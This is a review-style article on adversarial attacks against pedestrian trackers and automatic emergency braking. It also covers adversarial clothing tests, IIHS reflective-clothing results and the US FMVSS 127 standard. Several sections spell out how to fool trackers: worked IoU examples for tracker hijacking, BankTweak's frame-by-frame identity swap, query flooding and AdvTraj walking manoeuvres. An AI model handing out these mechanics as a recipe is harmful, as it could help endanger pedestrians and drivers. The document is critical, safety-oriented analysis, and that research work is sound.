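QDTrack compares the appearance of many image regions between frames. The attack doubled its failure rate from 14.6% but did not lengthen its gaps. SiamRPN++ matches a template of one marked person and does not run a detector, so lowering detection scores has little effect on it. This helps less in an automatic product, where a detector may have to find the person before the tracker can start. Single-object trackers are also vulnerable to other attacks, such as patches placed in the background.

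For the physical tests, Huang and colleagues printed the clothing and filmed it with a surveillance camera mounted at 3 metres indoors and 5 metres outdoors. YOLOv5 missed the person in 392 of 525 images, which the paper reports as a 74.8% success rate. The average score fell from 84% to 39%. The images do not form one continuous sequence, so the result does not show that a tracker would lose the person.

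Movement weakened the attack. In ten videos, the detector found people in ordinary clothes in every frame. It found people in the adversarial clothes in 9% of frames when they stood still and 36% when they walked, because moving arms and legs break up the pattern. If frames were independent, the chance of 30 misses in a row would be about 6% for a standing person and about two in a million for a walking one. Correlation between frames makes the real chances higher, but a walking person is still much harder to hide from a tracker.

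The pattern also transferred unevenly to other detectors. A version optimised on YOLOv2 reduced recall to 64% on a small YOLOv8 model but only to 92% on a small YOLOv12 model. Huang and colleagues tested a detector for driving, Sparse4D-v3, which combines information from several frames. The pattern raised its failure rate from 36% to 66%, which they attribute to steady suppression of detections over time. But AdvT-shirt, a 2020 pattern optimised without a term for consecutive frames, raised it to 65% in the same test, so the explanation is doubtful.

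### Moving a box instead of removing it

An attacker does not need a long gap if they give the tracker a false detection. Jia and colleagues call this tracker hijacking. Their attack removes an object's true box and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the same object, and its Kalman filter estimates that the object is moving sideways. When the true box returns, the predicted box may already be too far away to match it.

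Suppose a stationary person has a box 40 pixels wide centred at pixel 200, and the tracker accepts matches with an IoU of at least 0.3. A false box of the same size at 220 has an IoU of 20/60, or 0.33, so the tracker accepts it. If the filter then places the person at 210 with a speed of 10 pixels a frame, it predicts 220 for the next frame. The true box would still barely match that prediction. A second false box at 240 moves the estimate to 230 and raises the speed, so the next prediction is around 240 or beyond and no longer overlaps the true box.

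The error continues after the attack stops. With the settings above, the false track can last up to 60 frames, while the real object gets a new track only after six frames. Jia and colleagues describe how this could make a parked car seem to pull into the road, or the car in front seem to leave it.

The test used 20 driving clips, selected by hand from 100 random ones, with YOLOv3 and a tracker similar to SORT. All the targets were vehicles. An attack succeeded if the vehicle's box no longer matched any existing track when it returned. The attack needed two to three frames on average, and with three attacked frames it succeeded nearly every time. An attack that only hid the vehicle succeeded at most about 25% of the time when it lasted fewer than 60 frames. The test did not include a car's braking decisions.

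Jia and colleagues assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and tracker, and inserted the patches into recorded frames. They expected printed patches to work too, but left testing them for later work. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, cite a later paper that questioned whether printed patches would work, because one patch would have to remove the true box and create a false one at the same time. They also describe AttrackZone, a physical attack that uses a projector to take control of a single-object tracker's box, but only works in a dark scene.

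Hijacking also depends on how far from its prediction a tracker will accept a match. In *BankTweak* (2025), Shin, Kang and colleagues raised this limit as far as possible in trackers that also compare appearance, and they conclude that this effectively counters hijacking. Their results only partly support that conclusion. With the widest setting, hijacking lowered DeepSORT's identity score, IDF1, from 79.8% to 75.4% on the MOT17 pedestrian videos, but it still caused a large drop on the more crowded MOT20 videos, from 85.8% to 72.9%.

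### Swapping identities through the video feed

Other attacks swap the identities of two people who both remain tracked. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that does this when two people's paths cross. The attack targets ByteTrack and FairMOT. FairMOT uses one network to produce both the boxes and a description of each person's appearance.

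The attack makes a tracker confuse two people by adding a small disturbance to the video. The disturbance makes each person's appearance descriptor resemble the other's stored descriptor, and moves the centre of each person's detected box towards the other's predicted position. The shift in position is needed to fool trackers that match by position alone. Lin and colleagues report success rates above 95% on three sets of pedestrian videos, with an average of four altered frames. Attacks that only hid people could hardly reach 90%, even with 20 altered frames.

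The swap can last because the tracker updates its records after each match. FairMOT keeps a running average of each person's appearance, with a weight of α on the old average and 1 − α on the new detection. If α is 0.9, ten wrong matches reduce the weight of the original appearance to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The average then mostly describes the wrong person, and matches in unaltered frames reinforce the mistake.

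DeepSORT stores a list of recent descriptors instead of an average. A simple swap tends to reverse itself in this kind of tracker, because each person's genuine descriptors are still in their own list. BankTweak gets around this by altering five frames in a row. Take two people, A and B. During the first three frames, the attack inserts a descriptor resembling B into A's list, and an artificial one resembling neither person into B's, without yet changing any identity. In the fourth frame, it leaves B unchanged and alters A to match the artificial descriptor. Shin and colleagues give these example distances, where lower means more similar:

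| Detection | Distance to A's list | Distance to B's list |
|---|---|---|
| A, altered | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| B, unaltered | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The correct pairing has a total distance of 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92, and the swapped pairing has 0.07 + 0.07 = 0.14. B is closest to B's own list, but the tracker minimises the total, so it swaps the two people. The same happens in the fifth frame with the roles reversed. Each list now holds a recent, genuine descriptor of the other person, and the swap continues in unaltered video.

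On MOT17, BankTweak reduced IDF1 from 79.8% to 58.0% for DeepSORT and from 75.4% to 61.8% for StrongSORT, a later tracker based on DeepSORT. Shin and colleagues describe the identity swaps as persistent, but their results cover only the 11 frames after each attack, because they split the videos into 30-frame segments and attacked frames 15 to 19 of each.

Both attacks need write access to the video. Shin and colleagues suggest an attacker who intercepts the stream between a camera and a CCTV server, and who must also know the detector and the appearance network. In the main experiments, the method used up to 150 rounds of optimisation per frame, which would be difficult to finish before forwarding a live frame. Somebody with this much control could also replay old footage or cut the stream, but a guard watching the video would see nothing unusual during a subtle attack.

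### Trackers that carry learned queries between frames

Some newer trackers use a single network, without a separate matching program. The network represents each tracked person as a query, a list of learned numbers that it updates and passes from one frame to the next. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) presents two attacks on this design.

The first attack fills the tracker with false queries. The tracker can carry only a fixed number of queries from one frame to the next, and it tends to keep those with the highest confidence scores. If it has room for 100 queries and is following 90 people, 30 false queries with very high scores would push out 20 of the real ones. The second attack corrupts a person's query, either by making it as different as possible from the one in the previous frame or by pushing all its numbers towards zero, so that the network can no longer recognise the person.

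Neither attack is consistently more effective than earlier ones. On MOT20, where about 150 people are in view at once, flooding reduced the HOTA tracking score of MOTRv2 from 59.6 to 29.6. Daedalus, an older attack that fills the detector's output with false boxes, reduced it to 29.3. Corrupting the queries only reduced MOTRv2's score to 56.7, but it was the strongest attack on the earlier MOTR, reducing its score from 55.1 to 40.4. Query-based trackers are therefore vulnerable even to attacks that were not designed for them.

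The attacker again needs full knowledge of the model and the ability to change the image. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* also considers attackers near the camera who vibrate its image stabiliser with sound or disturb its signal with electromagnetic interference. These attackers would not need access to the video feed, but the experiments only simulated the effects in software.

### Confusing a tracker by walking

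Wang, Man and colleagues developed AdvTraj, an attack in which the attacker walks near a target in a way that makes the tracker transfer the attacker's identity number to the target. The attack changes neither the video nor anyone's appearance, and it can succeed even when the detector works perfectly. The attacker has to know the camera's position and angle and be able to see the target.

The attack relies on the assumption in most Kalman filters that people keep moving at a steady speed. Suppose the attacker approaches the target quickly from behind and then stops. The tracker expects the attacker to continue, so its prediction for them lands on the target. Suppose all boxes are 40 pixels wide and equally high, with these centres along the direction of movement:

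| Person | Predicted centre | Actual centre |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 105 | 85 |
| Target | 103 | 105 |

With the correct pairing, the attacker's boxes have an IoU of 20/60 = 0.33 and the target's have 38/42 = 0.90, for a total of about 1.24. With the identities swapped, the IoUs are 22/58 = 0.38 and 1, for a total of 1.38. SORT chooses the pairing with the higher total, so it swaps the identities. The target's prediction is only two pixels off, but if it had been exact, the two pairings would have tied at 1.33. The sudden stop brings the two totals close together, so a small, ordinary prediction error can determine which pairing SORT chooses. A sudden acceleration can have the same effect when the attacker starts ahead of the target.

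Wang and colleagues first tested computed paths in CARLA, a driving simulator. At each step, software used full knowledge of the tracker SORT to calculate where the attacker should move next. The tracker received exact boxes, and the attacker and target looked the same. Wang and colleagues ran 100 random trials in each of three situations: a surveillance camera, people crossing in front of a stopped car, and people walking alongside a moving one. The attack succeeded against SORT every time. The same kind of path, computed without knowledge of the other trackers, also succeeded against five of them at rates from 45% to 93%.

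In the real trials, a person performed one of two simple manoeuvres without a computer's help while the target walked in a straight line. The table shows the surveillance results for people in similar clothes. The rates without an attack come from people whose paths crossed at random.

| Tracker | Simulation: attack | No attack | Real trials: attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 100% | 0% | 30% | 8% |
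| ByteTrack | 89% | 0% | 40% | 12% |
| OC-SORT | 92% | 0% | 27.5% | 6% |
| Deep OC-SORT | 93% | 0% | 45% | 14% |
| BoT-SORT | 74% | 0% | 6.5% | 4% |
| StrongSORT | 84% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The highest success rate in real trials across these six trackers was 45%. Deep OC-SORT reached it here and again with people walking alongside a car, where 20% of crossings caused the same error without an attack. The real trials counted an attack as successful if one person's number passed to the other, while the simulation required both identities to swap and stay swapped. The drop from simulation to reality is therefore probably larger than the difference between the percentages. But an attacker who can try again on another day may not need a high success rate.

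Different clothing helped some trackers that compare appearance. The attack's success rate against Deep OC-SORT in the surveillance scene fell from 45% to 22.5% when one person wore black and the other white. SORT and OC-SORT, which use only position and movement, did not improve. In real trials, the attack succeeded against StrongSORT only when similarly dressed people were alongside the car, and then 15% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that StrongSORT's modified Kalman filter may be the reason, but they did not test the filter separately. In simulation, the computed paths still fooled StrongSORT in 77% to 85% of trials.

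A check for altered video or suspicious patterns would not catch this attack, because every frame is genuine. The recording would show only a person who hurried towards someone and then stopped. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker could claim to have stopped to pick up a dropped wallet.

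## Driving: when a missed pedestrian becomes a collision

After a car with pedestrian automatic emergency braking detects a person, it tracks them, estimates whether their path will cross its own, and decides whether to brake and how hard. An error can arise at any step, and a later step can correct it or pass it on. The person's distance matters a great deal, because a car that starts braking too late will hit them even if everything works from then on.

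### How long an attack has to last

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) towards a person standing in its path. It starts braking 0.3 seconds after the camera records the person, then decelerates at 8 m/s². It covers 11.1 × 0.3 = 3.3 m before the brakes act and 11.1² / (2 × 8) = 7.7 m while braking, so it needs about 11 m to stop.

If the detector would normally find the person at 30 m, an attack has to hide them until they are 11 m away. The car covers those 19 m in 1.7 seconds, or 51 frames at 30 frames a second. An attack with a 98% chance of hiding the person in each frame, independent of the other frames, would hide them in all 51 only about 36% of the time.

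These numbers depend on the product. If the tracker needs six frames to confirm a new track, and the 0.3 seconds don't already include that delay, the attack can end about 2 m earlier. Weaker braking helps the attacker more. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a firmware check in OpenPilot that limits braking to 3.5 m/s². At that rate the car would need 21 m to stop, and hiding the pedestrian for 24 frames would be enough to cause a collision.

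If the attack lasts beyond the 11 m point, the car still brakes but hits the person at a speed of √(2 × 8 × x), where x is the number of metres by which its stopping distance is too long.

| Distance at which the detector finds the person | Speed on impact |
|---|---|
| 12 m | no impact |
| 10 m | 15 km/h |
| 8 m | 25 km/h |
| 6 m | 32 km/h |
| 3.3 m or less | 40 km/h |

An attack that only delays braking can still do harm. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), for example, altered stop signs made a simulated car brake late.

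A patch that works only at 1 to 1.5 m, the range in which TriPatch was strongest, acts too late to prevent braking. It could still matter if the car releases the brakes when it loses the track. A car that began braking at the last possible moment is still moving at 18 km/h when it is 1.5 m from the person. It needs another 0.6 seconds to stop, so a tracker that keeps lost tracks for a second would let the car brake to a stop, provided the braking function uses the predicted position.

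Speed also changes how to interpret the drive-by test in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*. The car moved at only about 7 km/h, and the detector missed the pedestrian over the last four metres. At 40 km/h, a car would cover those four metres in 0.36 seconds and would already be too close to stop in time when it reached them.

### What can correct the error

Radar and lidar measure distance using reflected radio waves and laser light, so a printed pattern that makes a camera's detector miss a person should not hide that person from them. They help only if the software will brake in response to their readings when the camera's detector finds no one.

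Chen and colleagues compared safeguards by running OpenPilot in a driving simulator. They assumed a patch on the back of a car ahead, not on a pedestrian, and imitated its effect in software by adding 10 to 38 m to the distance that the camera's network estimated. Every run without a safeguard ended in an accident. An emergency brake with an independent sensor prevented all of these accidents, but one that relied on the same corrupted distance prevented only 19%. A driver without an emergency brake prevented 40%.

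The simulated driver took 2.5 seconds to react. In the example above, the car covers 28 m in that time, so a driver who notices the danger when the person is 30 m away cannot stop in time. A driver who reacts within one second needs 19 m to stop. But in the simulation, cutting the reaction time to one second raised the share of prevented accidents to only 53%.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. When an attack corrupted both distance and steering, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but adding the firmware check and an emergency brake reduced this to 50% to 52%. The firmware check may be the cause, because the driver and the check without an emergency brake prevented only 38%. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the drop to the emergency brake overriding the driver.

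Path prediction matters most for someone who is still on the pavement. A person one metre outside the car's path who walks towards it at 1.4 m/s will enter it 0.7 seconds later, so the car has to brake before they step into its path. If the tracker has just lost them and started a new track, that track contains little information about their speed, and the prediction step may treat them as standing still. An identity switch could therefore delay braking for someone about to step into the lane, even if it would make no difference for someone already there.

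*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) followed a small position error through a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator. The attacker was a second car that shared sensor data with the victim and falsified positions by up to half a metre. This made a stopped vehicle that slightly blocked the victim's lane appear to be outside it. In 4 of 10 cases, the victim braked late, with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision instead of 2.6. The cars used lidar, so lidar does not protect against false data that enter after the sensor.

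Later frames can correct an early miss only if there are enough of them. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports closed-road tests of a real self-driving vehicle in which a pedestrian suddenly emerged from behind an obstruction. The vehicle reacted too late in 11 of 15 runs, even without an adversarial pattern. An attacker could combine such an obstruction with a pattern. If a person first comes into view 15 m ahead of the car in the example, the pattern has to work for about 11 frames rather than 51.

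### Tests of complete driving systems

Some researchers argue that studies of attacks on detectors overstate the danger because the rest of the car compensates for most of the errors. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested this with published attacks that hide stop signs from detectors. They filmed printed signs from 45 m down to 4 m and measured how often each detector found them in each distance band. They then simulated a car that missed signs at random at the same rates.

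The attacks hid the stop signs in about 45% of frames on average, but the car never ran one at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The attacks worked mainly at long range. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 m to stop, and one attacked detector still found the sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 m. That gave the tracker enough detections to keep tracking the sign until the car braked.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances that determine whether the car stops, and the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points. They applied the same change to an adversarial T-shirt from 2020. The table shows how often the simulated car hit the pedestrian, with ten runs per cell.

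| Speed | Original T-shirt: YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Redesigned: YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 20% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 100% | 50% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 100% | 80% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The averages are 47% for the original T-shirt and 82% for the redesigned one. At 40 km/h they are only 7% and 57%, because a slower car can get closer to the person before it has to brake, and the patterns work badly at close range. At 5 to 10 m, neither T-shirt hid the wearer from YOLOv2 or YOLOv3 in any frame.

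These rates may still be too high. The attack affected the only source of detections, so no radar or lidar could correct it. The pedestrian results also include no runs with ordinary clothing for comparison, and a detector can miss distant people without an attack. YOLOv2, for instance, never found an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 m, roughly the distance the car needed to stop from 35 mph. However, losing frames at random makes the attack look weaker, because it breaks up the long gaps that a real pattern might cause.

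Evidence from production cars comes mostly from traffic signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide signs from four commercial car models without knowledge of their software. Two of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car worked every time and the other 28 had no effect, so the overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. A low average across products is therefore a poor guide to the risk for owners of one susceptible model.

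The four cars' resistance may not carry over to pedestrians. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly store a detected sign and its location until the car has passed it, so the attack fails if the system detects the sign even once. A system can't store a pedestrian's location in this way because the pedestrian may move.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* gives a different reason why success rates overstate the danger. A car would still brake if the detected box covered only someone's upper body, so the paper counts an attack as successful only if no box overlaps the person. This is sensible, but such a box can still mislead a car that estimates distance from the box's height. Since a person's height in the image halves when their distance doubles, a box around the upper half of somebody 15 m away could make them appear to be 30 m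 away.

Newer driving systems use a single network to plan a path directly from sensor data, so they may have no separate detector to attack. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on four such planners with recorded driving data. On one driving log, the patch raised the collision rate of two planners from 16.7% to 33.3% and of a third from 8.3% to 25%. These figures are all multiples of one twelfth, so the log may have contained only about a dozen scenes. Across many logs, one of the planners had a collision rate of at most 3.7% under attack. A patch of random texture had a 100% attack success rate on one planner but did not change its collision rate.

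A detector's error rate seems to predict very little about collisions. Most attacks optimised only against a detector failed against the whole system, but they failed for specific reasons, and an attacker who knows the car's stopping distance can design an attack that avoids some of them.

### Braking for no reason

A car that brakes hard unnecessarily can also cause a collision. If it brakes at 8 m/s² from 40 km/h and the driver behind brakes equally hard 2.5 seconds later, that driver needs a gap of 28 m to avoid hitting it.

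False braking is usually easier to cause than a failure to brake. A false person has to last only until the tracker confirms a track, which may take three to six frames, while a real person has to stay hidden for 51 frames. The difference is larger if the car remembers what it has detected. Suppose a car has five separate chances to detect a sign and remembers any detection, and an attack works half the time at each chance. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work all five times, which happens in 3% of cases, but to create a false sign it has to work only once, which happens in 97%. A manufacturer can require more frames before hard braking, but this also delays braking for real people.

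Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, also found it easier to stop a car than to steer it. They tested patches in the CARLA simulator against three complete driving programs from a public competition. Their patches stopped all three. Patches meant to steer the car changed the direction the networks predicted, but rules based on GPS or the steering controller overrode the predictions. One program left its lane only after the researchers switched off its rules. All three programs used cameras without radar or lidar, and the simulator displayed the patches without its usual lighting effects, both of which favour the attacker.

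In *Dynamic Deception* (February 2026), Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues hid a pattern in a picture of a red camellia, a flower that roughly resembles a stop sign, and printed the picture on pedestrians' shirts in CARLA. The pattern was meant to make the driving program report a stop sign at a junction where the researchers had removed the real one, not to hide the pedestrians.

One shirt was too small to have much effect, so in some runs two pedestrians each wore half of the picture and lined up in the car camera's view. They either stood still or walked along the pavement at about the car's speed, which kept the picture in view for longer. The researchers counted a run as a success only if the car stopped completely while the program was detecting a stop sign.

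| Pedestrians and shirts | Full stops in 10 runs, standing | Full stops in 10 runs, moving |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, any shirt | 0 | 0 |
| Two, with both halves of the adversarial picture | 0 | 5 |
| Two, with only the left or right half of it | 0 | 3 or 2 |
| Two, with both halves of the unaltered flower | 0 | 3 |
| Two, with only the left or right half of the flower | 0 | 3 or 2 |
| Two, with plain shirts | 0 | 1 |

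The comparison between moving and standing carriers is fairly convincing, because a difference of five stops to none would be unlikely to arise by chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.03). The evidence that the adversarial pattern itself made a difference is much weaker (p = 0.14 against plain shirts and p = 0.65 against the unaltered flower). When the pedestrians moved, the unaltered flower even produced a higher ratio of stop-sign to pedestrian reports than the adversarial version.

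The program also tended to report stop signs at this junction, about six times per run with no pedestrians present. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tested only one driving program at one junction, because only that program, of the 27 available to them, stopped properly at stop signs. A real attacker would also have to match the car's speed without the simulator's exact measurement of it.

### Who would attack a vehicle

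None of these vehicle studies documents anyone using an adversarial pattern against a car on a public road, so any ranking of attackers' motives is partly guesswork.

Pedestrians who evade a car's person detection mainly endanger themselves. Someone seeking compensation might arrange to be hit, but they could not control the speed of the impact, and faking an injury would be much safer.

An attacker could give the clothing to someone they want to hurt, but this method would be very unreliable. The wearer would have to step in front of a car with a susceptible detector, at a distance and angle at which the pattern works, while the driver was not paying attention. The attacker could be far away at the time, but the garment would remain as evidence. Clothing seems more likely to cause harm by accident. Someone might wear a pattern to avoid surveillance cameras and then cross a road, or an employer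 might hand out workwear that happens to confuse a detector.

People who want to stop a vehicle have clearer motives, such as robbing its passengers, stealing cargo or protesting against driverless cars. The simplest method is to stand in the road, since the car should stop for them. A pattern on a wall or road surface works without the attacker being present and can affect every passing car that uses the same model. Wong and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who knows the camera network's parameters but cannot change the patch after placing it.

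Saboteurs might want to disrupt traffic or damage a manufacturer's reputation, and may have more money and time. Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker can buy or rent the same model of car and study it, which would also let a saboteur rehearse in private. False braking would probably suit a saboteur who wants disruption, because the attack has to succeed in fewer frames. A failure to brake for a pedestrian would damage the manufacturer more, but it is harder to cause and could kill someone.

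Attacks that stop a car therefore seem most worth testing. For missed pedestrians, unusual but innocent clothing deserves at least as much attention as deliberate attacks. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that asked industry testers to comment on research, reports that these testers had already seen a system miss pedestrians because of ordinary clothing colours, for example when the clothes blended into the background.

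### Reflective clothing and production cars

The best evidence on clothing comes from a track test for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American road-safety organisation. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 models (a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester) towards an adult dummy at 40 km/h at night. The dummy crossed the road from either the near or the far side.

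The dummy wore black clothes, black clothes with a reflective jacket, black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothes. The crosswalk was unlit, or lit at 10 lux or at the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends. The cars used low beams, except in an additional test with high beams, black clothes and no road lighting. Kidd and Spivey ran up to three trials for each combination of outfit, lighting and crossing direction, stopping early if two in a row gave a clear result.

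The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 trials. The Honda hit it in 84% of its 55 trials, the Mazda in 88% of 59, and the Subaru in 2% of 53, which is a single collision. The study does not give collision counts for each outfit and lighting level, but IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) lists the average reduction in speed:

| Outfit | Road lighting | Honda | Mazda | Subaru |
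|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | none | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black | 10 lux | 9% | 31% | 100% |
| Black | 20 lux | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| Black, with high beams | none | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | none | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 10 lux | 0% | 58% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 20 lux | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | none | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | 10 lux | 0% | 0% | 82% |
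| Reflective strips | 20 lux | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| White | none | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| White | 10 lux | 95% | 33% | 100% |
| White | 20 lux | 62% | 32% | 100% |

Any reduction below 100% means a collision, so the missing counts can be partly inferred from these averages. Where the average is 0%, the car hit the dummy in every trial. The Honda did so in eight of its twelve low-beam combinations, and the Mazda did so in all three with reflective strips. Every other average for these two cars is below 100%, so each car hit the dummy at least once in every combination of outfit and lighting.

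Darkness alone does not explain the failures. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% on average for the dummy in black, but did not slow at all after the researchers added reflective strips to the same clothes. The Honda's average reduction in speed fell from 39% to 0%. The Honda also slowed less for white clothing at 20 lux than at 10, so more light did not always help.

The Subaru's one collision may have been worse than IIHS suggests in its press release. IIHS says the car slowed by more than 80% in that run, but 82% is the average for the combination. Judging by the number of trials, that average covers five runs. If the car stopped fully in the other four, it slowed by only about 10% in the fifth.

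Radar did not prevent the failures. Two of the three systems combined radar with cameras. These were probably the Honda and the Mazda, because Chen and colleagues describe Subaru's system as vision-centric. The Honda had been rated "advanced" in an earlier IIHS night test, in which the dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers.

Automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, according to IIHS, but has a negligible effect on dark roads, so poor performance at night was unsurprising. The more worrying result is that two cars performed worse when the dummy wore clothing meant to make people visible to drivers. The study covered only three cars, with a few trials per combination, which is too few to establish how common the problem is. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have made the dummy look like separate segments rather than a whole person. Road workers usually wear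 such strips on bright orange or yellow clothing, which might preserve the human outline, but the study did not test this.

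## Driving: safety rules and vehicle tests

Regulators test the whole car by driving it at a dummy and checking whether it stops, so the result depends on tracking, path prediction and braking as well as detection. The scenarios are fixed in advance and don't include anyone trying to make the car fail. Security rules do assume an attacker, but they mostly require manufacturers to analyse the risk and let manufacturers choose the tests.

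### What the US standard requires

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) is the US rule on automatic emergency braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued it in May 2024 for passenger vehicles, trucks and buses of up to 4,536 kg. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, NHTSA estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives a year in pedestrian and rear-end crashes combined. It also reports that 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, which is why the standard includes tests in darkness.

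NHTSA (2024) amended the standard in November 2024 and summarised it as four requirements. Cars must have a collision warning and automatic braking, avoid hitting the test devices on a track, pass two false-activation tests, and alert the driver to malfunctions. Pedestrian braking must operate at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h.

The track tests cover a narrower range. An adult dummy crosses from the right at walking pace or from the left at a run, a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars, and an adult dummy stands in the lane or walks ahead of the car. The car's speed ranges from 10 km/h to 50 km/h for the hidden child, 55 km/h for the standing adult, 60 km/h for the other crossings and 65 km/h for the adult walking ahead. Testers repeat some scenarios in near darkness (0.2 lux or less), with low beams and again with high beams.

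The adult dummy wears a black top and blue trousers, so manufacturers know in advance what the pedestrian in each test will look like. The standard therefore provides little information about how cars respond to pedestrians in other clothing, even though reflective strips alone could keep a car from braking in the IIHS track test.

### One contact is a failure

A car passes a pedestrian test only if it doesn't touch the dummy. Manufacturers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, and NHTSA refused. A car braking at 8 m/s² stops from 10 km/h in about half a metre, so the manufacturers were asking for roughly that much extra stopping distance.

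They also asked for repeat runs, such as a rule that a car passes a test if it succeeds in five of seven runs. Suppose a car has a 90% chance of avoiding the dummy in each run, independently of the others. It would pass a five-of-seven rule 97% of the time, but it would pass 20 different tests, with one run each, only 12% of the time. Even a car with a 99% success rate would fail at least one of the 20 tests 18% of the time. NHTSA refused this request too, and the standard sets no limit on how many tests the agency can run on a car.

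The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, argued that braking varies too much for such a strict criterion. It cited NHTSA's own research on three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 40 km/h a car travels 1.7 m in that time, so a car that would otherwise have stopped just short of the dummy hits it at about 19 km/h. An attack that delays braking by four or five frames would have the same effect, so a car that barely passes the standard has almost no margin against such an attack.

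NHTSA replied that manufacturers control the variation between their own vehicles and that the standard doesn't prescribe when a car should start braking. The agency acknowledged that real roads have "variability that cannot be tested in an efficient way through an FMVSS". Deliberate attacks are an extreme case of this variability because the attacker chooses the variation.

Unlike the track tests, the general duty to brake for pedestrians isn't limited to one outfit. But it specifies no amount of braking, and NHTSA declined to define "operate" when manufacturers asked. It would probably be hard to show that a car breaches this duty by failing to detect one person in an unusual jacket.

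The malfunction requirement is also unlikely to help against adversarial patches. It covers faults and loss of performance caused by a blocked sensor, such as a camera covered in dirt. A patch on someone's clothing leaves the camera working normally, so the car has no fault to report.

### The false-activation tests

In one of the two false-activation tests, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and the plate can produce a strong radar reflection. In the other, the car drives between two parked cars that are close to its path but do not block it. The car travels at 80 km/h in both tests, and automatic braking must not add more than 0.25 g of deceleration (about 2.5 m/s²).

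Neither test includes a picture of a person or an optimised pattern, so a car could pass both and still brake for a poster. Ordinary scenes can also cause false braking. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trucking magazine article, reports that truck drivers have blamed overpass shadows and guardrails on bends. NHTSA has been investigating false braking in certain Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints. Heavy trucks fall outside FMVSS 127, but these examples show that two test scenarios can cover only a small part of the problem.

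While preparing the rule, NHTSA considered accepting documentation of a manufacturer's development process instead of these tests. The final rule kept the tests, which are objective and easy to repeat. Documentation could have covered many more causes of false braking but would have been harder to check.

### The proposed delay

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main compliance date from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small-volume manufacturers, and companies that complete or alter vehicles, would have until September 2032 instead of September 2030. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

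NHTSA has proposed extending the automatic emergency braking deadline by two years, but some reports treat the change as final. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, for example, says NHTSA "has extended" the deadline. NHTSA's own press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, uses similar wording in its headline, but its text describes a notice of proposed rulemaking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), published on 2 December, confirms that the current rule still requires compliance by 2029.

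NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". According to NHTSA, preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no figures, so we don't know how many models failed or whether they did worse with pedestrians or with other cars. NHTSA adds in the notice, quoted by Land Line, that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles, which would then be barred from sale.

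This is a marked change from 2024, when NHTSA called compliance by 2029 practicable. Its evidence included IIHS tests in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. The share of cars that avoided it in every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years. NHTSA also pointed to one car that had met the performance requirements, although the Alliance objected that it did not avoid contact in every run of the hardest test. The earlier and later positions are not necessarily inconsistent. The IIHS tests used a stationary vehicle, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well cars detect a pedestrian in the dark. The law also allows NHTSA to set standards that no existing car fully meets, if manufacturers can be expected to develop the technology in time.

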